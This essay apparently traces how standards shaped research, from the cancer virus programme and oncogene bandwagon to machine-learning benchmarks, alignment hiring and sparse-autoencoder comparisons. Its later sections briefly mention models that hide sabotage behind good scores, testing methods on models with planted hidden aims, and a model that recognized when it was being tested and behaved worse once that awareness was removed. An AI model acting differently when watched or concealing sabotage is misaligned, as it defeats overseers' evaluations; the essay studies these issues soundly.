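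Reform was slow. According to the Cancer History Project (1974), the board adopted the recommendations as its policy, but in June the head of the committee overseeing them thought it was too soon to judge how the programme was handling them. The Cancer Letter (January 1976) reported that Moloney, the programme's chief, was defending it, saying it did some of the best basic research anywhere. Fujimura recounts that the institute broke up the programme in 1980 and moved its parts elsewhere, by which time it had cost almost \$1 billion.

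Moloney had a point about the basic research. In 1970 David Baltimore and Howard Temin independently discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some viruses use to copy RNA into DNA. Baltimore worked with mouse leukaemia virus from the programme's stocks. The enzyme soon became an everyday tool for copying genes, and the programme's supply office sent it to laboratories that did not study cancer viruses. Toyoshima's *Proposal for prevention and treatment of cancer* describes how, in the mid-1970s, Dominique Stehelin, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and Peter Vogt used molecular techniques to study the cancer-causing gene of a chicken virus. They found a close relative of it in normal cells. The virus had evidently picked up the gene from its host, so the search for a viral cause had led to a cause among the cell's own genes.

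Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, later said that this knowledge justified the entire cancer budget since 1971. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody knows what ordinary grants would have produced with the same money. Viruses cause perhaps a tenth of human cancers, but the kind the programme concentrated on causes only a minority of those. The Starnberg group's finalization thesis, that outside goals can't guide basic theory until that theory is mature, fits the programme's failure to produce a vaccine. It fits the value of the by-products less well, since researchers made those discoveries with materials funded for a practical goal.

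### Oncogenes and doable problems

Fujimura interviewed and observed cancer researchers up to 1986, while large numbers of them were moving into work on oncogenes, the altered forms of normal genes that can make a cell cancerous. She called this movement a "bandwagon", meaning that many people and organizations had committed their resources to one approach.

Before the mid-1970s, immunologists, hormone specialists, geneticists and virologists each studied cancer in their own way and had no common account of its cause. Oncogene researchers offered them what Fujimura calls a "standardized package" of a theory and the techniques for testing it. The theory was that cancer begins when a chemical, radiation or a virus alters certain genes that every cell has. The techniques were those of recombinant DNA, which let biologists cut, copy and read genes.

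The package offered other researchers problems that were "doable", which even an important problem may not be. Oncogene researchers posed questions that people could investigate with the new techniques, in laboratories that were already suitable or could be cheaply equipped, and that would satisfy funders and journals.

Standardizing the techniques took several years and a lot of work by specialists. Separating DNA fragments by size had once required a centrifuge and "golden hands". A simpler method, which pulls the fragments through a gel with an electric current, made the task routine. The Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert gave a gene to a student who had no sequencing experience, and in seven months the student had read about 1,000 bases correctly. A widely used manual of recipes appeared in 1982. Companies sold the enzymes, and a non-profit collection mailed gene probes to anyone who paid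 for upkeep and shipping. By 1986 machines routinely did sets of tasks that would once have been enough for a thesis.

Copying the TEA laser had required contact with somebody who had built one. The molecular biologists spent years turning that kind of skill into kits, machines and written steps, after which beginners could do without most of it. At the end of 1983, a researcher told Fujimura that his next steps were obvious. He would identify a protein, then clone and sequence its gene. He said this might not solve the cancer problem but would give some information.

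The National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth \$5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth \$103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth was probably relabelling, since the agency had only created the category in 1983 and applicants had a reason to use a fashionable word. But its support for genetic manipulation in cancer research, an older category, also grew, from \$16.3 million in 1977 to \$194.4 million in 1987.

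Fujimura says that the package gave researchers what Kuhn would call normal science. This happened without agreement across cancer research, where clinical and epidemiological work continued separately. The newcomers did share a local exemplar, the work on the chicken virus and its cellular relative, which they could imitate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* describes an alternative to the Kuhnian paradigm, Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli's "repertoire", which is a well-aligned set of skills, materials and habits that a group of collaborators uses. The oncogene laboratories had something that would fit either description.

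### What the bandwagon left behind

The institute's budget was nearly flat in the early 1980s, so money for oncogenes had to come from other research. DeVita said in 1983 that spending on chemotherapy had fallen by about 30 percent in six years, for scientific reasons. Fujimura thinks other areas suffered too, simply because their budgets did not grow. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York moved from immunology to molecular biology and changed its leadership to match. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen papers a year, and one of Fujimura's respondents complained that young scientists avoided fundamental problems because they needed quick data to win a grant. By 1984, Fujimura says, people were joining oncogene research mainly because others had, as in Arthur's model of lock-in through increasing returns.

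Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto, biologists at Tufts University, think this entrenched a mistake. *Why is it that despite signed capitulations, the war on cancer* argues that the American cancer effort adopted the premise that cancer comes from mutations in a cell's DNA, and that this reductionist starting point explains its disappointments. Sonnenschein and Soto look for the cause in how cells in a tissue interact. Their view is a minority one, and the successes of the genetic approach count against the strong version of it. Trastuzumab, approved in 1998 for some breast cancers, and imatinib, approved in 2001 for a form of leukaemia, both act on the products of oncogenes.

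Immunology is a better candidate for a field that the bandwagon wrongly pushed aside. From 2011, drugs that block the immune system's inhibitory signals became major treatments for melanoma and several other cancers. They might have arrived sooner without the rush to oncogenes, but the people who developed them also relied on cloned genes and other products of molecular biology. The bandwagon may therefore have given immunology tools while drawing funding away from it.

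Researchers using the package could also correct its theory. Experiments in the 1960s had shown that cancer cells can stop forming tumours when fused with normal cells, which suggested that normal cells contain genes that hold cancer back. In 1986 researchers including Robert Weinberg, a leading promoter of the oncogene theory, cloned the first of these tumour suppressor genes, using the techniques that had spread with that theory. Cancer researchers then had to accept that losing a gene can matter as much as activating one. They still saw cancer as a disease of the genes, a view these results supported.

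### Tools, tests and framings compared

| | What people standardized | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometry | Instruments and the procedures for marking them | Thermometers of the same type giving different readings |
| Mouse leukaemia screen | A procedure and a benchmark | Trials in patients, but only for compounds that had passed |
| Special Virus Cancer Program | Materials and a problem framing | Continued failure to find a human virus, which was never decisive |
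| Oncogene research | Tools, procedures and a problem framing | Experiments with the same tools, for the details of the theory |

In all four cases the standardized tools were useful to people who did not share the original theory. The damage came from the benchmark and the framings, and it was greatest where the standard determined which evidence people could see. Regnault could buy a second thermometer and compare, but a chemist whose compound had failed on L1210 had no easy way to find out whether the problem lay in the compound or the mouse model.

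Changing a standard was also easier when people could carry old results over to the new one. Physicists could correct an air thermometer's readings by a small amount and keep a century of data. A survival score from a leukaemic mouse can't be converted into a prediction about colon cells, but the cancer institute had kept samples of many old compounds and could test them again on the new panel. A field that expects to change its measure can prepare by storing its raw material as well as its scores.

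These cases moderately support the lock-in claim about benchmarks. The leukaemia test remained the first test in the drug screen for about thirty years, although people had noticed its bias well before that period ended. The cases support the claim about framings more weakly, because the virus hypothesis was reasonable when the institute adopted it and the genetic account of cancer has held up fairly well.

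These four cases are famous, so they are not a random sample. Historians write about programmes that succeeded or caused a scandal, and a standard that a few laboratories adopted and then dropped leaves little to write about. Suppose that 10 of 100 early standards led to something valuable. If historians describe 80 percent of the valuable ones and 5 percent of the rest, their books will contain 8 successes and 4 or 5 failures. A reader would conclude that early standards succeed almost two thirds of the time, when only one in ten did.

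The cancer cases aren't independent either. The same institute paid for much of the work, and many tumour virologists moved to oncogenes because the attack on the virus programme had threatened their funding. Fujimura also chose to study a bandwagon that had already formed, and admitted that it is an open question whether such packages matter as much elsewhere. A fairer test of the lock-in claim would list the standards people proposed in some past decade, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened to each.

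## Machine learning benchmarks as a substitute for agreement on theory

The mouse leukaemia screen was one benchmark in one drug programme. AI researchers later organized most of their discipline around benchmarks without first agreeing on what intelligence is. This makes AI the strongest modern counterexample to the claim that research can't become routine until researchers share a paradigm.

The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) tell this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, drawing on archives and 45 interviews with people in universities, companies and government, including officials who had introduced formal evaluation to the field. They also tracked how often researchers published on five approaches to AI, using 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 in 14 leading venues.

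### Rival schools without a common test

The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of artificial intelligence soon pursued different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, tried to imitate human thinking. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons that learned from examples. McCarthy and Minsky began as close colleagues at MIT, but McCarthy left to start his own group at Stanford and later lamented that the groups had become "separate empires".

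The schools had no way to settle their disputes. Some researchers valued a theory for resembling the brain, and others for resembling the mind or for its mathematical rigour. Their computers were too weak for realistic problems, so they demonstrated their ideas on toy ones, such as stacking virtual blocks. Success on these rarely carried over to harder problems, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

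DARPA, the American defence research agency and then the main funder of AI research, didn't press researchers to agree on a theory. It gave a few leading researchers large grants with few conditions, starting with \$2.2 million for MIT in 1963. Its programme managers often couldn't judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied partly on how nervous a speaker looked in front of other grant holders. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules written by people. These systems failed outside narrow tasks, and much of the money for AI disappeared.

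These disputes are good evidence that the field was pre-paradigmatic.

### The speech-recognition contests

Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. DARPA funded a speech programme in the 1970s, but the teams tested their systems on different tasks, so their results were hard to compare.

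In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Every team would transcribe the same recordings, which none of them had heard before, and the most accurate team would win the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods. This arrangement is called the common task framework.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

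where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that a system substitutes, leaves out and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "show me the ships in port" and the system writes "show the ships in a port", it has left out one word and inserted another, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. The score is crude. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" counts the same as writing "a" for "the".

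Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 between two systems. Carnegie Mellon's used hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when DARPA invited five more teams.

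John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system and was on the winning side, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical approach didn't originate in the contests, since researchers at IBM had worked on it from the early 1970s. But the contests gave both camps what decades of argument had not, a result on the same recordings.

### How a score replaces an expert judge

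A benchmark and the contest around it can do much of the work of an exemplar, in four steps.

1. The organizers choose the problem. A student doesn't have to decide whether recognizing speech requires a theory of grammar, because she has a set of recordings and has to reduce the errors.
2. They fix the standard of success before anyone starts, so she can't redefine success to suit her method.
3. A program calculates the score. She can make a change, see whether the errors fall, and keep or discard it without asking her supervisor.
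4. The winners publish their method, and next year's entrants start from it.

The third step is the most relevant to the shortage of supervisors. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch says that perhaps five graduate students can evaluate a given paper and its code in detail. The benchmark shows everyone else what the paper contributes.

Researchers at first resented this. One complained to the linguist Mark Liberman that it was like being back in first grade. But the same people soon began testing their systems as often as they could, according to Liberman, who compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game (Campolo 2025, *State-of-the-Art*).

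Campolo calls the process "normalizing" research, meaning that researchers keep setting theoretical conflicts aside so that steady work can continue. In his commentary, he hypothesizes that benchmarks spread more as a way to pacify engineers whom funders distrusted than as an ideal way to choose between theories. He compares them to the cost-benefit analysis that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted under political pressure. His hypothesis fits the speech contests well, since DARPA could make a linguist's grant depend on entering a system without having to persuade her that her theory was wrong.

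Machine learning research became only partly routine. Koch and Peterson describe training a large neural network as a matter of intuition and trial and error, with possibly thousands of false starts. This is very different from following written steps, as a technician would. But judging the results did become routine, which let newcomers do much of the trial and error unsupervised.

The field absorbed many newcomers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, rose from about 1,500 in 2012 to about 9,500 in 2020. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks contributed to this growth by clarifying what researchers were supposed to do. But salaries, free software and faster chips also attracted people, and their study didn't measure how long newcomers took to become productive.

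### From many approaches to one

Competitions soon spread to information retrieval and computer vision. In 1993 Bell Labs researchers introduced MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous in the field. Conferences and companies began to run their own contests, and leaderboards tracked the best score on each task over time. Eventually researchers nearly always needed a record score to publish in the leading venues, though it wasn't always enough.

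For about 25 years, benchmarks didn't lead researchers to a single approach. Decision trees, which people can read as a series of questions, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines, which had attractive mathematical guarantees, took over in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian models rivalled them in the 2000s. Researchers still cared about things other than accuracy. Many papers included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to design methods that needed little data.

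In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about ten percentage points below that of its nearest rival. Its design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Its builders had trained it on graphics chips using over a million labelled images. In Koch and Peterson's data, publication on neural networks surged in 2013 while publication on the other approaches stayed flat, so the other approaches' share of the growing field shrank.

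Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture" devoted to one approach (ever-larger neural networks) and one value (predictive accuracy). They say the field gave up explainability, efficient use of data and computing power, and links to mathematical theory. The safest way for a researcher to get a record score was to make a small change to the model that held the current record. Influence also moved to companies with large amounts of data and computing power. In 2022 the American government spent more than \$6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least \$20 billion.

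*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version of their paper, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. The networks were also opaque, which made it harder for reviewers to judge them by anything except their scores.

### Lock-in or a correct choice

A field can concentrate on one approach because it is difficult to leave or because it is the best one available. The history of benchmarks counts against the first explanation, since they helped overturn the favoured approach in speech recognition in 1988 and in computer vision in 2012. Koch and Peterson also concede that the monoculture brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI, which decades of free exploration had failed to do.

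In 2017 the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. LeCun replied that refusing to use better methods until a theory explains them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. He was criticizing work that is easy to prove things about, while alignment researchers use the same image to criticize work that is easy to measure.

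Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the best case on the other side. They point out that most researchers turned away from neural networks in the late 1990s because support vector machines did better on benchmarks, though neural networks later surpassed them. Researchers had also built early neural translation systems by 1997, but an older statistical method dominated for many years afterward. A new method has to compete with one that has years of tuned settings, software and training recipes behind it. This is the kind of increasing return that causes lock-in in Arthur's model. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them despite poor scores, much like the stubborn researchers in Zollman's simulations.

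These examples don't quite show that the benchmarks were wrong. Neural networks needed chips and datasets that weren't available in 1997, and benchmarks showed their strength within a few years of those becoming available. But a score measures how well a method works now and gives little information about how well it might work with better tools. If everyone had chosen methods by their scores in 2000, AlexNet might not have existed in 2012.

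Deep learning therefore looks like the correct choice for accuracy and for building systems with broad abilities. It's much harder to say whether another approach could have produced capable systems that people understood better, because few people pursued one at a similar scale. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the innovations a field has lost. They compare the case for diverse research to the case for protecting species whose future uses nobody knows. That is a reason to keep some diversity, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to pay for. One of their proposals would be fairly easy to adopt: a conference could rank papers under several rules, such as one that rewards novelty and another that rewards benchmark scores, and accept the best from each.

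### A few datasets for most of the work

The evidence of lock-in is clearer for particular datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. According to Koch's (2023) summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, the study covered 43,140 papers and 137 communities, each working on one task.

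They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community has $n$ datasets and papers use them $x_1, \dots, x_n$ times, with mean $\bar{x}$, the index is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

A community that used four datasets 25 times each would score 0, while one that used one of them 85 times and the others 5 times each would score 0.6. Koch and colleagues found that concentration within communities was high and rose over the period, though the trend was much weaker in language research. On average, researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks 53 percent of the time, even when their own community had made some for the purpose. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

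Some of this concentration is necessary, because a score means little unless people can compare it with other scores on the same data. But in the AIhub interview, Koch suggests that researchers may choose a less suitable dataset because reviewers recognize it, which would be an example of the lock-in Arthur described.

Among facial recognition researchers, for example, eight datasets accounted for 72.3 percent of use. The creators of two popular datasets withdrew them because they included people's faces without consent, but researchers went on using them long afterwards. This was partly because the withdrawals were poorly publicized, so the difficulty of switching datasets doesn't fully explain it. The study measured only concentration, and Koch stresses that it didn't test whether concentration had distorted progress or harmed anyone.

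### Why the scores were informative

Reusing a dataset this much ought to make its scores unreliable. A machine learning researcher normally splits the data in two, trains a model on one part and tests it on the other. Textbooks advise restricting access to the test part, because anyone who sees many scores can use them to tailor a model to that part.

The following illustration shows how bad this could get. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no questions, and somebody submits $k$ answer sheets that she filled in by tossing a coin. She reverses every answer on the sheets that score below half, then answers each question with the majority vote of all the sheets. Her expected score is about

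$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 sheets, she gets about 60 percent right without knowing anything about the subject, and would still get only 50 percent on new questions.

Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2025) asks why this did so little damage. Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts most criticisms of them but argues that they rank models reliably even when their absolute scores are misleading. When Recht and others collected new test images for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

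Hardt reports that models also rank similarly on quite different datasets, such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. So a team that picked its design by ImageNet score would usually have picked a good design for other images too.

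Hardt doesn't expect this luck to continue automatically. Language models train on much of the internet, so one model may beat another because it was trained on more material like the test. Training every model on the same practice data before testing can correct for this. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders, as adding a weak candidate can in an election. Once a new model is at least as good as the model that judges it, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

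### Whether a benchmark is a paradigm

A defender of Kuhn could reply that AI researchers did have a paradigm after 1987, namely the benchmark. Hardt describes benchmarks as a "research paradigm" in a 2024 conference talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks*. Koch and Peterson compare small gains on a leaderboard to normal science, and Campolo says accepting a benchmark starts a form of puzzle-solving.

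But a benchmark alone provides less than an exemplar, because it sets a puzzle and a standard without showing how to solve the puzzle. In sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 gave 160 teams the same data on children's lives, asked them to predict outcomes such as school grades, and scored their predictions. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with a few variables, so later researchers had no impressive solution to imitate. The speech contests did provide one, because the hidden Markov model won and DARPA made the teams share their methods. AlexNet became such a solution in computer vision.

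Researchers can share a benchmark without sharing a paradigm in the wide sense. In the 1990s and 2000s, people who used decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks competed on the same datasets but shared very little else, and they disagreed about theory and about what made a model good.

This history counts heavily against the strong claim. DARPA organized productive research in a divided field by fixing a task and a score, and the exemplar came out of the contest. DARPA did change the subject, since transcribing speech is a much smaller problem than understanding intelligence, but the method works by making a small problem routine while leaving the large question open.

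The case is consistent with the weak claim, because lasting results came once researchers had a local exemplar to build on, but it changes what the claim implies in practice. Kuhn warned social scientists that they couldn't legislate agreement on fundamentals. DARPA got an exemplar within two years after imposing only a score and backing it with money, although it helped that a good method already existed.

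### When the method transfers

Speech recognition suited benchmarking because the score measured something close to what people wanted. Anyone who knows the language can check a transcript against the recording, and a system that gets far fewer words wrong is nearly always more useful.

Protein structure prediction is another example. Every two years, biologists compare computer predictions with structures measured in laboratories, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold eventually did so well that many considered the prediction task solved. Drug designers who need a protein's shape can use AlphaFold's predictions. But Koch and Peterson note that AlphaFold didn't explain how a protein folds, so its score in the comparison was a poor guide for anyone who wanted to understand the process.

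Lotfi and colleagues doubt that alignment is like either task. They argue that whether a photograph contains a bird is a fact about the world, whereas people have to decide through discussion what counts as an aligned or safe system. They add that decades of use have shown that ability scores roughly track real progress, but nobody has yet shown this for safety scores, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Without that evidence, researchers could quickly improve scores on whichever measure happened to catch on first, whether or not it tracks safety.

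Their distinction is too sharp in places. Whether a model has secretly sabotaged a piece of code is also a fact about the world, even if it is hard to discover. But a score based on visible behaviour may be the same for an honest model and for one that hides what it is doing.

Who does the testing also matters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that AI evaluation is a closed cycle, in which the people who decide how to test systems also build them and benefit from their use. DARPA was at least a customer with its own reasons to want accurate transcripts.

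A benchmark can therefore do for alignment what it did for speech only if the score tracks the real goal. Hardt's results suggest that the score doesn't have to be exact, but it should rank methods in the same order as the outcome people care about. Researchers could check the ranking on cases where they know the outcome independently, for instance by testing methods on models in which they have planted a hidden aim. If the methods that score best are no better at finding the planted aims, training more people or machines to raise the score would only produce more work on the wrong problem.

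## Standardization in alignment research so far

Alignment organizations already hire as though parts of the field had a settled way of working. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Employers mostly wanted "Iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments on an agenda that someone else has set. They also wanted people who needed little guidance, because supervisors are scarce. They gave the most weight to recommendations from known researchers who had worked with the candidate, ahead of publications and interviews.

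An Iterator's job sounds a lot like puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for an earlier MATS report and concluded that a programme can produce a useful Iterator fairly quickly by giving a technically able person a problem and a supportive community. "Connectors", who link experiments to theory and start new agendas, take much longer to develop, and they learn mainly by arguing with experienced researchers. Most small organizations had one Connector, the founder, and wanted staff to pursue the founder's ideas. Funders preferred proposals in a few existing directions to proposals in many new ones.

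This could mean that each organization has a local exemplar for its staff to imitate, or that each has a founder who decides what counts as progress. In the second case, staff still need the founder to judge their results. The shortage of supervisors suggests that the second case is common, though neither set of interviews measured it.

In 2024, few organizations wanted another Connector, and predictions about future needs varied. In the 2025 interviews, a majority of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experiments.

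MATS describes its 2025 report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and gives no number for the "majority". One person conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS also trains junior researchers for these employers, so it has a stake in the answers. A reader who asked how well the 2024 report had held up was told that MATS hadn't expressly checked. The interviews are decent evidence about whom organizations want to hire now, but much weaker evidence about whom they will want to hire in 2027.

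### The dispute over "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers draw opposite lessons from Kuhn about what to do next.

Some people want the field to reach normal science as soon as possible, because research looks most productive then and many more people can join in. In a modest version of this view, researchers tentatively adopt some principles, work out the consequences, and later stop to check whether their direction is right. The main objection is that choosing the right paradigm may be at least half the work, and a bad one could waste years the field doesn't have. The best reply is that nobody knows how to aim for a good paradigm in advance. Paradigms grow out of individual researchers' decisions and the social networks that spread their ideas, so waiting may not improve the choice.

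Others think the search for a single paradigm constrains the problem too early. They divide alignment into three questions: what kind of AI system people will build, what would count as good behaviour, and how to get that behaviour from that system. Researchers could then compare several answers to each question. Two researchers might agree that future systems will resemble today's language models but disagree about whether a well-behaved system always obeys its user. Adopting a single paradigm would settle both matters at once, even if only one was ready to be settled. These critics also worry that a paradigm modelled on natural science would give too little weight to usefulness.

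A good reply is that their division is itself a proposed paradigm, although a flexible one. It is also hard to say what anybody should stop doing, since few researchers treat their own agenda as the only one worth pursuing. But funders told yams and colleagues that they prefer a few existing directions, and if they do, newcomers will mostly choose among those.

Another group argues that people misread "pre-paradigmatic". John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, has advised researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to work hard to explain their frames, tools and agendas, as a step towards a shared paradigm. His critics reply that schools don't reach a paradigm by explaining themselves to each other. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm wins by solving "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". On this view, a researcher should find a problem that rival camps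 also consider important and solve it with her own methods.

On the better reading of Kuhn, a result can win over rival schools by solving a problem they already recognise. Electricians who disagreed about nearly everything had all seen the Leyden jar, so Franklin's explanation of it impressed people outside his own school. In Wentworth's defence, researchers would have to do much of the explaining he recommends just to find out which problems their rivals care about. Alignment may also have few problems that rival schools all recognise, because researchers disagree about which past results were progress. One proposed test is to take results that most people now regard as progress and check what researchers thought of them when they came out. Citations could serve as a rough measure.

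Kuhn's scheme may also be a poor guide to this field. He supported it largely with his own case studies, and critics want "paradigm" and "normal science" defined precisely and the theory tested on data from the decades since he wrote. They add that physicists try to understand the world, whereas alignment researchers want to build an AI system that is good for humanity. On this view, alignment researchers agree on the goal and are confused mainly about how to reach it. A science of AI agents might also look more like biology than physics, with researchers understanding the broad picture long before the mechanisms.

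The complaint about evidence is fair, but researchers agree about goals less than it seems. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) analyses how researchers in language processing specify alignment and finds that studies often leave unclear what they are aligning a system to, whose values they mean and how far their results should generalize. As a result, the studies often lack a shared basis for comparison. Two researchers who both want an AI system that is good for humanity can still disagree about whether an experiment made progress toward one.

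In *There is no royal road to alignment*, a philosopher of science calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic but doubts that the field is as peculiar as it looks from inside. The essay offers no alternative to building models and testing them, which seems right. The label "pre-paradigmatic" describes the field's disagreements but not how to end them, so it is more informative to look at what happened when alignment researchers standardized something.

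### Sparse autoencoders and how they spread

The clearest case comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to use these to identify which concepts the model is using. But a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and stores them as overlapping patterns.

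A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses $z$ to rebuild the activations as $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are numbers that the network learns, and $\sigma$ turns small values into zeros. In a common version, training minimizes

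$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second counts the non-zero entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that count. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. If a feature is active mostly in passages about baseball, researchers label it "baseball". They can then use it to detect the concept, or set it to a high value, which they call steering, and see whether the model starts writing about baseball.

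Two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed in autumn 2023 that the method could find readable features in small language models. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 a few weeks later. By then, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale up the method and to study its basic science. That summer the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia displayed the features with labels written by language models.

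A student could now start work without training anything, and had plenty of what Fujimura called doable problems. Researchers could also compare autoencoders by scoring how accurately each rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features, and a program could calculate this score without a supervisor's help.

They knew much less about whether the features were useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that each earlier success was a detailed study of a single example, that comparisons with other methods varied in rigour, and that surprisingly few people had published negative results.

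### The comparisons of 2025

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested autoencoders against simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers and assembled 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed it. To test detection, they measured how often a method ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it. To test steering, they had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept ($c$), its relevance to the user's instruction ($i$) and its fluency ($f$), and combined the ratings as

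$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so fluent text unrelated to the concept scores 0.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
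| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with the feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. This simple calculation beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. Even counting words detected concepts better than the autoencoder features that Neuronpedia had labelled. But when Wu and colleagues used their training examples to choose the feature, most of the gap in detection disappeared. This suggests that many good features had bad labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that weak labels partly caused the gap. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

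A month later, Kantamneni and colleagues published a test in conditions where autoencoders should help, such as when training examples are few or some labels are wrong. On average, classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to win, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they write that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage vanished each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also suspected that the standard score, accuracy in rebuilding the activations, was a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

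Then Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, worked better than autoencoders and took little compute. In March 2025 their team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on autoencoders.

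By the end of the year the team had changed its strategy as well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems where researchers can measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal they can't test directly. It recommends trying simple methods first and designing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, uses an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, when researchers subtracted the pattern of activations for this awareness, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 percent.

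### What the defenders replied

Some defenders argued that the comparisons tested the wrong thing. The hypothesis that a classifier based on a few readable concepts may work better in new situations concerns interpretability in general, so its failure is little evidence about autoencoders in particular. The main attraction of an autoencoder is that it may reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas anyone who already knows which concept to look for, and has labelled examples of it, can train a probe.

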